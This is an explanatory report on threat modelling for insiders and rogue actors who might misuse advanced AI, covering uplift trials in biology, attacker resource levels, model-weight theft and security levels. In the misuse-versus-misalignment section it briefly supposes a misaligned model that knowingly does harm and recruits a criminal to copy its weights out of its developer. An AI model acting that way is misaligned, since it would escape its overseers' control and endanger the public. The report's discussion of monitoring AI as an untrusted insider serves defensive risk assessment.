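# Threat models for insiders and rogue actors who might misuse advanced AI

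## What a threat model is, and who might misuse advanced AI

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and what would have to be true for them to succeed. Computer security specialists write threat models before deciding which defences to build. Developers of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now do the same when deciding how to test a new model, how closely to guard it and whom to let use it. These developers worry most about people using AI to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with attacks on computer systems. A threat actor is the person, group or state that might cause the harm, and some recent threat models also count AI systems as threat actors.

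*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the aim of misuse threat modelling as a realistic picture of the most plausible pathways to severe harm and the damage to expect from each. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Developers use that picture to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would make severe harm significantly easier to cause than existing tools do, and therefore needs stronger safeguards. An improvement in an actor's chance of success, compared with what was available before, is usually called uplift.

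What an actor can do with a model depends partly on the form of access they have. Model weights are a trained model's learned numbers, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. An instance is one running copy of a model, and many instances can share the same weights. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer, a browser or other software. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or instead of public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its developer, Anthropic, was using an early version internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

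### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Security assessors distinguish between "threat" and "risk", which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, provides a standard set of definitions. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. Its cause, called a threat source, may be a hostile attacker, a careless employee, a failed component or a storm. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether in a machine, a procedure or the way managers run the organisation. Risk combines how likely the harmful event is with how much damage it would do.

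A group that hopes to plan an attack with a chatbot's help is a threat source. If some wording gets the chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, the chatbot has a vulnerability. The risk depends on how likely the group is to try, how likely it is to succeed, and how many people would suffer. The risk is low when nobody wants to exploit the vulnerability, or when the chatbot has no information that would help even a determined group.

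NIST divides likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack, once begun, does harm. It prescribes no rule for combining the numbers, but the simplest is multiplication:

risk = P(attempt) × P(harm, given an attempt) × size of the harm

Suppose a group has a 1 in 50 chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 1 in 20 chance of success if it does. The yearly chance of harm is then 1 in 1,000. A model that doubles the group's chance of success doubles the risk, even if the group is no more likely to attack. AI can also change the chance of an attempt. Shah and colleagues observe that societies limit deliberate harm partly by making it difficult and partly by deterring it, since most people fear prison. AI that helped an attacker escape detection would weaken that deterrent, though they add that AI may also help the police and that the balance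 is unclear.

Assessors can estimate the likelihood of accidents from past frequencies. For hostile actors, NIST recommends basing the estimate on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting (the choice of whom to attack). One reason to treat the two differently is that adversaries, unlike accidents, respond to defences. They may wait, pick a softer target, commit more resources or change their method. NIST calls this threat shifting.

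### Two ways to break a threat into parts

Intelligence and security analysts commonly treat a threat as a combination of intent, capability and opportunity to do harm. NIST uses a similar set of three, with targeting instead of opportunity.

The other breakdown is means, motive and opportunity, which criminal investigators use to connect a suspect with a past crime. Delaney and colleagues apply it to harm that AI companies' employees or models might do in the future. Means is the technical ability to do the harm, including the ability to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination to do it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the access controls and monitoring in place. The research non-profit METR sorts its evidence on AI agents under the same headings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and defines opportunity as whether an attempt could succeed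 against the safeguards.

Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer can argue for safety on the grounds that any one of them is missing. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to weaken first, because models keep improving. Arguments from lack of opportunity are strongest when testers regularly attack the controls. Delaney and colleagues think most safety arguments will eventually rest on lack of motive, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

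Threat models of AI misuse need a slightly finer division, into four attributes. They correspond to the older breakdowns as follows.

| Attribute | What it covers | Intent, capability, opportunity | Means, motive, opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What an actor wants to bring about, and how firmly | Intent | Motive |
| Capability | The skill and knowledge an actor can apply, with or without AI | Capability | Means |
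| Resources | The money, people, equipment and time an actor can commit | Capability | Means |
| Access | Which version of a model, and which systems around it, an actor can reach | Opportunity | Opportunity |

The fit is not exact. Both older schemes include resources in capability or means, as do Delaney and colleagues, who define an insider's means as the insider's own skills and resources plus the uplift from the company's models. Separating resources from capability is useful because AI does not affect them equally. A chatbot can explain a technique in a minute but cannot provide a laboratory. Access is narrower than opportunity, which also includes the state of the target's defences. An unpatched server or an unlocked door gives an attacker an opportunity, but it is not an attribute of the attacker, so it belongs under vulnerability.

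### Insiders, outsiders and rogue actors

An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation, or special knowledge of it, who may harm it, deliberately or not. Official definitions vary in breadth. An outsider has neither the access nor the knowledge. A rogue actor is a person or group that acts for harmful ends without the authority of a state or of the organisation it belongs to.

Insider and outsider describe a person's position, while rogue describes a lack of authority, so either an insider or an outsider can be rogue. An engineer who copies model weights to sell them is a rogue insider, and a lone extremist is a rogue outsider. A military hacking unit that attacks a foreign AI company is an outsider but not a rogue actor, because its government sent it. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or recruited is harder to place. He betrays his employer as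 the weight-selling engineer does, but he has a state's money, patience and expertise behind him. Under the definition above, he is an insider but not a rogue actor, and an assessor who grouped him with aggrieved people acting alone would badly underestimate his resources.

Insiders and outsiders can also work together. Delaney and colleagues include in the insider threat at an AI company employees and contractors who work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. These insiders might misuse a model, steal it, or tamper with it so that the damage passes to others.

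### Misuse, and harm an AI causes on its own initiative

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from three other sources of harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. Their example is a model that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

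Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a special sense. They count an AI as knowing the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if the model could never put it into words. A loan-scoring system that has learned a bias against a minority therefore counts as misaligned, even though nobody would describe it as plotting.

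Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the two need different defences. Against a hostile user, a developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, restrict access to vetted customers and guard the weights. Vetting customers does nothing about a hostile model, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. They also warn that the two areas can overlap, for example if a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company.

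Their definition of misuse is too narrow for a study of insiders because it includes only uses that go against the developer's intent. That works for a stranger who abuses a public chatbot, but it works poorly when the people who run the developer direct its model to a harmful end, because the harm is then what the developer intends. The broader definition, harm that a person causes by using an AI, covers both cases.

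### Describing what attackers do, and describing who they are

Computer security has well-developed models of attackers, but most describe behaviour. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reviews the main ones. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack on a computer network into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a tool, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, sets up a channel for remote control and then carries out the aim of the attack. A defender tries to stop the attack at any one of these stages. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics that the US non-profit MITRE compiled from real incidents. Security teams use it to imitate known attackers and find gaps in their defences. MITRE ATLAS extends the catalogue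 to attacks on AI systems.

All three use evidence from past attacks to help an investigator work out what an intruder will probably do next, or which known group left the traces. A developer about to release a new model must instead anticipate people who might misuse it but have not yet done so, and who may have been unable to do anything similar before. Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which developers must prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would make them possible. The pressure is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. As Zhang stresses, the developer cannot recall such a model, monitor how people use it or cut off anyone's access.

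This is the case for attribute models, which describe an actor by what they have and can do. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The first two are capabilities and the other four are largely resources. Zhang leaves out intent because the model classifies only the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. Access is not a separate attribute either, although privileged access to restricted systems is included as a level of infrastructure.

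Without a description of the attacker, the results of safety tests are hard to interpret. If a model solves a hacking task once in a hundred tries, how alarming that is depends on whether the attacker has the time and money for a hundred tries or only for five. Yet when Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as of April 2026, three policies had none for either weapons or cyberattacks. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific description came from Magic, a developer of AI for programming, whose policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing.

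Attribute models are hard to check because there have been few incidents to compare them with. Zhang had to borrow the levels for several attributes from research on terrorist groups and conventional hackers, and nobody yet knows how well those levels predict who could do harm with AI. A list of attributes also doesn't show how an attack would unfold. An assessor still needs the stages of a behavioural model for that, and can then ask whether a given actor could get through each stage. Zhang used one such model, the kill chain, as one of four sources for the six attributes.

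### One harm, two actors

Imagine two people who each want to black out a large city by attacking the computers that run its electricity grid. One is a disgruntled engineer at an AI company. The other is an extremist who has no connection to the company but once worked as a technician for a power utility.

Both intend the same thing, but the extremist is more committed. He has held his beliefs for years, while the engineer's grievance is a month old and might fade with a new job offer. Their capabilities are nearly opposite. The engineer can get more out of a model than almost anyone, and could retrain it, but knows nothing about power grids. The extremist knows the equipment but uses AI as any customer would. Zhang points out that a small cell of home-grown extremists may be similarly uneven, short of money and facilities but knowledgeable about its field and able to take its time.

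The engineer and the extremist differ most in their access. The engineer may be able to reach the company's newest model before release, perhaps in a version without safety filters that developers keep for testing. The extremist can use the public product, which refuses plainly harmful requests and whose maker may be monitoring them, or an open-weight model. Zhang cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. Their resources also differ. The engineer has savings, free evenings and the use of the company's computers until someone questions it, while the extremist has three friends, a few thousand dollars and no deadline.

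The engineer still needs knowledge of the grid, which the model might supply, and a way to keep the company's logs from exposing him. The extremist still needs a better model or a way past the safeguards on the one he has. Refusals and account bans obstruct the extremist but have little effect on an engineer with an unfiltered version. Strict limits on who may use that version and colleagues who read the logs are greater obstacles for him. If the extremist recruits the engineer, each supplies most of what the other lacks, so an assessor who profiled them only separately would underestimate the danger.

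## Capability: what an actor can do and what AI adds

Part of an actor's capability is the skill and knowledge they already have. The rest is uplift from whatever AI system they use. For one actor and one task, uplift is the difference between two chances of success:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best tools otherwise available)

The same model gives some people more uplift than others, because a user has to know what to ask, recognize wrong answers, and be able to act on correct ones. Testing a model on its own therefore shows how much help it can provide, but not how much a given person could use.

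Skill with AI is separate from knowledge of the harmful field. In the blackout example, the engineer had the AI skill and the extremist had the field knowledge. AI skill includes choosing a suitable model, wording requests, checking answers against each other and connecting the model to other software. Field knowledge helps with some of these tasks, since a person who knows the subject asks sharper questions and catches more mistakes.

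### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on, such as a recipe or a wiring diagram. Tacit knowledge is what they learn only through practice or by working beside someone who has it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three types. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons, because experts keep it secret or do not realise that a learner lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle, which people cannot acquire from a description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people absorb it by taking part, as drivers learn the unwritten habits of a city's traffic.

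A chatbot should help most with relational tacit knowledge, because somebody has often written down the detail that an expert forgot to mention, and the chatbot can keep answering follow-up questions. It can coach a person in a bodily skill, but the person still has to practise, and it is a poor substitute for years in a working laboratory.

This matters because the need for tacit knowledge limited what past bioweapons programmes achieved, even with state funding, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, she found that skills stayed with the teams that had developed them and were hard to pass on in writing. Secrecy and bad management made sharing them even harder.

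### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine already provides the same help, the model adds little. People who doubted the danger of early chatbots argued that this was the case, since the models had learned from public text. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, replies in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

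The first controlled studies supported doubts that AI adds much to an actor's capability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy from GPT-4 over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND had teams plan imaginary biological attacks with and without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

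Any estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Zhang notes that analysts find it hard to establish a shared one. Most trials compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, which measures what AI in general adds. A developer releasing a new model needs to know what that model adds to those already available, including open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found several open-weight models quite comparable in capability to frontier models and could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Compared with existing models, a new one might add very little risk even if AI as a whole has added a great deal, so successive developers could each truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk rose.

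Developers also have to decide how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reviewed its members' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that several refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum concedes that "significant" is ambiguous, so each company has to use its own judgement.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote as an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes capability in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Actors start with different rungs in place, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The danger depends on the gap that remains. A chatbot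 that explains uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person without centrifuges or uranium hardly any closer to a bomb, but the explanation may be all that a state with both is missing.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026), but it was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of that question, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025.

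The trial gave 153 people with minimal experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Staff gave both groups safety training and a short course in using AI, but taught them no laboratory methods. For each of five tasks, participants received only a goal and had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

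The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, they estimate they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is about as much as those figures support.

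Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and some hindrance, but its upper end is well below a fourfold gain.

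### Novices at a computer

Another team also found a roughly fourfold gain the same month. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on biology problems solvable at a computer. (The lead author is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy.) The team came from SecureBio, Oxford, Berkeley and the AI data company Scale AI.

Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer design and coding problems, each either with AI or without it. Those with AI could consult several models and compare the answers. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it.

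Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which is higher than the ratio of the percentages, since 17 per cent is closer to three and a half times 5 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent without AI. The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, who had ample time, whereas the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. All the results on the written questions come from the same ten people.

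The models alone often outscored the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The novices missed much of the help the models could give because they did not know how to get it or when to trust it.

AI made no significant difference on one long virology exercise, where the group without it scored 58.2 per cent and the group with it 53.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody needed help finding it. The result is harder to interpret because an instruction was omitted and the models sometimes refused to help. It is still consistent with the idea of marginal risk, that a model adds less when the user already has the document that matters.

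### Why the two trials disagree

The age of the models does not explain the gap, because both trials used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones. Safety filters do not explain it either, because they were switched off in the laboratory trial.

The tasks themselves explain part of the difference, because a written question requires only an answer, while laboratory work requires someone to act on it. A British government study cited by CSIS is consistent with this. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet, but the study did not show that they could carry one out.

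Some of the evidence supports the conclusion that AI supplies explicit knowledge and that a lack of tacit knowledge stopped the novices at the bench. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration conveys some techniques better than text.

The results for individual tasks are less consistent with this pattern. Growing cells was expected to be difficult because it relies on technique that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half the internet-only group succeeded, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA depended much more on explicit knowledge, such as reading genetic sequences and choosing the right pieces, yet the models frequently gave wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan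 Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent bad advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

A novice would struggle to catch that sort of mistake. Skill with AI may matter as well. In a DNA design exercise from the computer-based study, participants who could program scored 77.8 per cent with AI and 16.7 per cent without. The two DNA tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that models of that generation could help with such work when the user and the format were suitable. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. However, participants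 who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Better models should make fewer errors in explicit advice, so the part of the barrier that came from bad answers may shrink quickly. The part that comes from a lack of hands-on skill should shrink more slowly, unless automated equipment takes over the manual work.

### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Test scores have risen, however. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, working alone, get 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about level with teams of top human virologists. Chan and colleagues also describe an analysis by researchers who consider the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated and who showed that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live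 virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance was missing in parts of the 2025 trial, so this is a serious objection to relying on the trial's result, but it does not establish how many novices could follow the guidance.

The largest recent trial tested planning. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using an unnamed pre-release model and some using only the internet. Participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject, except in the nuclear group, which required no training. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. Seven of the eleven authors did the work while at Amazon.

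Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the gain on at least one measure of quality was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The gain also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one they had written without AI. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the revised model no longer met the threshold.

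Experts judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones, but neither field showed material uplift. A developer therefore cannot assume that expert-level answers from a model will lead users to produce much better plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are informed guesses.

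All these trials cover only part of the route to an attack. The laboratory trial did not require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. Guerra points out in the RAND interview that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway, and that testing the risk from end to end is very hard.

### Novice, trained scientist or team

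How AI helps an actor carry out a harmful project depends on the skills and resources the actor already has. Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to work in an unfamiliar one. Experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. States gain less relative to what they could already do, but a small improvement may matter more in absolute terms when they can combine it with specialists, private data and advanced facilities.

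The calculation below, which uses invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose the project has two stages, getting the plan right and carrying it out, and the model helps only with the plan. The chance of overall success is the chance of getting the plan right multiplied by the chance of then carrying it out.

| Actor | Gets the plan right, without and with AI | Carries it out | Succeeds overall, without and with AI | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
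|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20%, 80% | 1% | 0.2%, 0.8% | 4 times | 0.6 points |
| Scientist from a neighbouring field | 20%, 80% | 50% | 10%, 40% | 4 times | 30 points |
| Specialist team | 80%, 90% | 80% | 64%, 72% | 1.1 times | 8 points |

The novice and the scientist get the same help with the plan and the same fourfold relative gain. But the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100, because the second stage blocks almost every attempt. The scientist gains most, having already been able to do the practical work and lacked only the plan. The team gains less because it had little left to learn. The example may overstate the novice's gain, since it assumes that the novice gets as much from the model as the scientist does, and both trials give reasons to doubt that.

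The evidence for this ranking is still thin. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI in the cell-growing task. But the trial admitted only people with two weeks or less of hands-on practice in the relevant laboratory methods, so it provides little evidence about people with substantial training. Chan and colleagues want developers to report uplift separately for each level of expertise, which would be more informative than another average.

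The table leaves out one advantage of teams, which is that they can combine one member's skill with AI and another's skill in the laboratory. For experts, uplift may also mean finishing a project sooner or taking it further. CSIS gives the example of researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs and found 16 that worked. A novice could have done little with those designs, because the work also took specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive screening. A well-resourced laboratory, or an insider with the right training, could add such a tool to existing skills and equipment.

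The Frontier Model Forum found that its member developers' cyber thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally do not address highly skilled, well-funded ones, though it acknowledges that the latter could do the most harm. One argument for this focus is that, as Transformer reports, people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise to do it with biology, and help for novices weakens that protection. Another is that novices far outnumber specialists. In the invented example, 50 novices who each made an attempt would add as many expected successes as one scientist. Which group adds more risk therefore depends on how many people of each kind would try. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a small gain for many attackers against a large gain for one.

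## Resources: money, people, equipment and time

An actor's resources (money, people, equipment and time) do not always match their capability. A gifted hacker may be unable to pay for a server, and a rich group may have no member who can do the work. The group can hire skilled people, but it still has to find them, judge their ability and trust them with the plan.

Zhang distinguishes the equipment an actor already has, which determines the steps they can take immediately, from money, which determines what they could still acquire. A microbiology student with a key to a university laboratory may be able to use expensive instruments but have almost no savings, while a drug gang may have plenty of money but no such instruments. The university can also take back the student's key, so Zhang ranks equipment that an actor owns above equipment that someone else lets them use.

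The value of extra people depends on how well they work together. Zhang cites a 2008 study by Asal and Rethemeyer that linked the size and connectedness of terrorist organisations to how lethal and successful they were. Members of a large, organised group can specialise, work on several problems at once and pass on what they learn. Time can partly make up for a lack of other resources, since a patient actor can save money, study, wait for a good opportunity and recover from failed attempts.

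AI makes it easier to turn money into capability. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more. Earlier tests with small budgets therefore underestimated what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the same model. AI agents that do the work of staff could also let actors attempt more with fewer people.

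### RAND's five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to stop attackers from stealing trained models, combines these resources into a single scale with five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study.

| Level | People | Expertise | Budget | Time | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None |
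| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure, no prior access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major hacking infrastructure, no prior access (insiders have access but far less of everything else) |
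| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several professions, including hacking, spying and physical operations | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of publicly known techniques | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

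Each row describes roughly the most capable operation at that level. OC1 includes many hobbyist hackers, and OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations. OC5 covers the few highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The OC levels classify operations, so one organisation can work at several of them. A capable hacking group that attacks thousands of targets indiscriminately is operating at OC1 or OC2, even if it could run a higher-level operation against a single victim. A developer therefore needs to consider both the resources an attacker has and how much of them it would commit to stealing the developer's model.

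The budgets can also understate a state's resources. At OC4, $10 million for 100 people is $100,000 each for the year, which may leave little for tools after salaries, but state agencies already have many of the tools they need. RAND warns against judging the feasibility of an attack by its full cost, including development, because a state can reuse methods it has already paid for. A newcomer would need much more money to mount the same attack.

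A single scale also assumes that resources increase together. By definition, each level includes the capacities of those below it, so no level fits a rich group with little skill or a lone expert with years to work. RAND acknowledges this simplification and advises readers to choose the level closest to the attacker they have in mind, then adjust their defences where that attacker differs from it.

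### From attackers to security levels

RAND pairs each level of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should be likely to stop OC3 operations. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that one could "plausibly" claim that such a system would stop most OC5 operations.

The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, from password guessing to bribery, to decide which defences each security level needs. Experts helped them rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each level of attacker against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them are needed only at SL4 or SL5. The researchers adjusted the results with the experts, partly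 to add backup layers in case a defence failed.

These ratings are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If 50 independent attempts each had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 92 per cent. A developer facing many weak attackers may therefore need better security than it would need against any one of them. The ratings for the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, are the least certain, because the experts disagreed more about them and many of the most advanced state operations never become public.

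Other RAND researchers have since used the same scale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 facilities where developers could run their models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five levels of attacker to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and add measures beyond those that protect weights. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought thieves were more likely to target the weights.

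Resources are a weaker guide to who could steal an insight than to who could steal model weights. Someone can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for OC1 attackers, because these methods depend on the victim's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

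An attacker also needs resources to use what they steal. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. A new training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the resources the attacker could devote to the theft and those the attacker or a buyer could devote to using what was stolen.

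### Why insiders share a level with crime syndicates

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. A syndicate has ten experienced professionals and up to a million dollars but has to break in, while an insider may have almost no budget and no hacking experience but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either requires a similar investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

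OC3 therefore describes a syndicate's resources, but for an insider it mainly describes how hard the attack is to stop. An employee with $500 and a few free evenings would be at OC1 on budget and headcount, but even SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An assessor who looked only at budget and headcount might wrongly conclude that SL1 was enough.

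The label can also mislead an assessor about an employee planted or recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who therefore has the resources of OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address this threat at ISL4 by recommending sealed compartments for sensitive research, so that a planted employee can reach only one part. Recording access separately from resources avoids both mistakes, because the assessor can then describe an insider with no money and one backed by a state.

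### What past attackers spent

RAND's budgets are expert estimates for attacks on computer systems. Records of terrorist attacks provide some evidence of what people have spent on causing harm. Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and media reports to study 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

Half of the 40 plots Oftedal studied cost between $1,000 and $10,000, and seven cost less than $1,000. Five cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and three cost more, including the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Police stopped another three before the plotters had spent anything, and she could not estimate the cost of the remaining two. Her headline figure, that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, includes the three with no spending.

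These figures understate the full cost. Oftedal left out food and housing, and counted spending on disrupted plots only up to when they were disrupted. Many cells also used propaganda and training camps that larger organisations abroad had paid for. The sample covers only the 40 best-documented of the 110 cells known to have plotted attacks in the period.

Cells with more money were not more likely to carry out their plans. Oftedal found that 53 per cent of entirely self-financed cells launched an attack, compared with 21 per cent of those with outside support. This does not mean money was a handicap, because self-financed cells also tended to be smaller, with simpler plans and no financial ties to known terrorists, which gave the police fewer chances to notice them.

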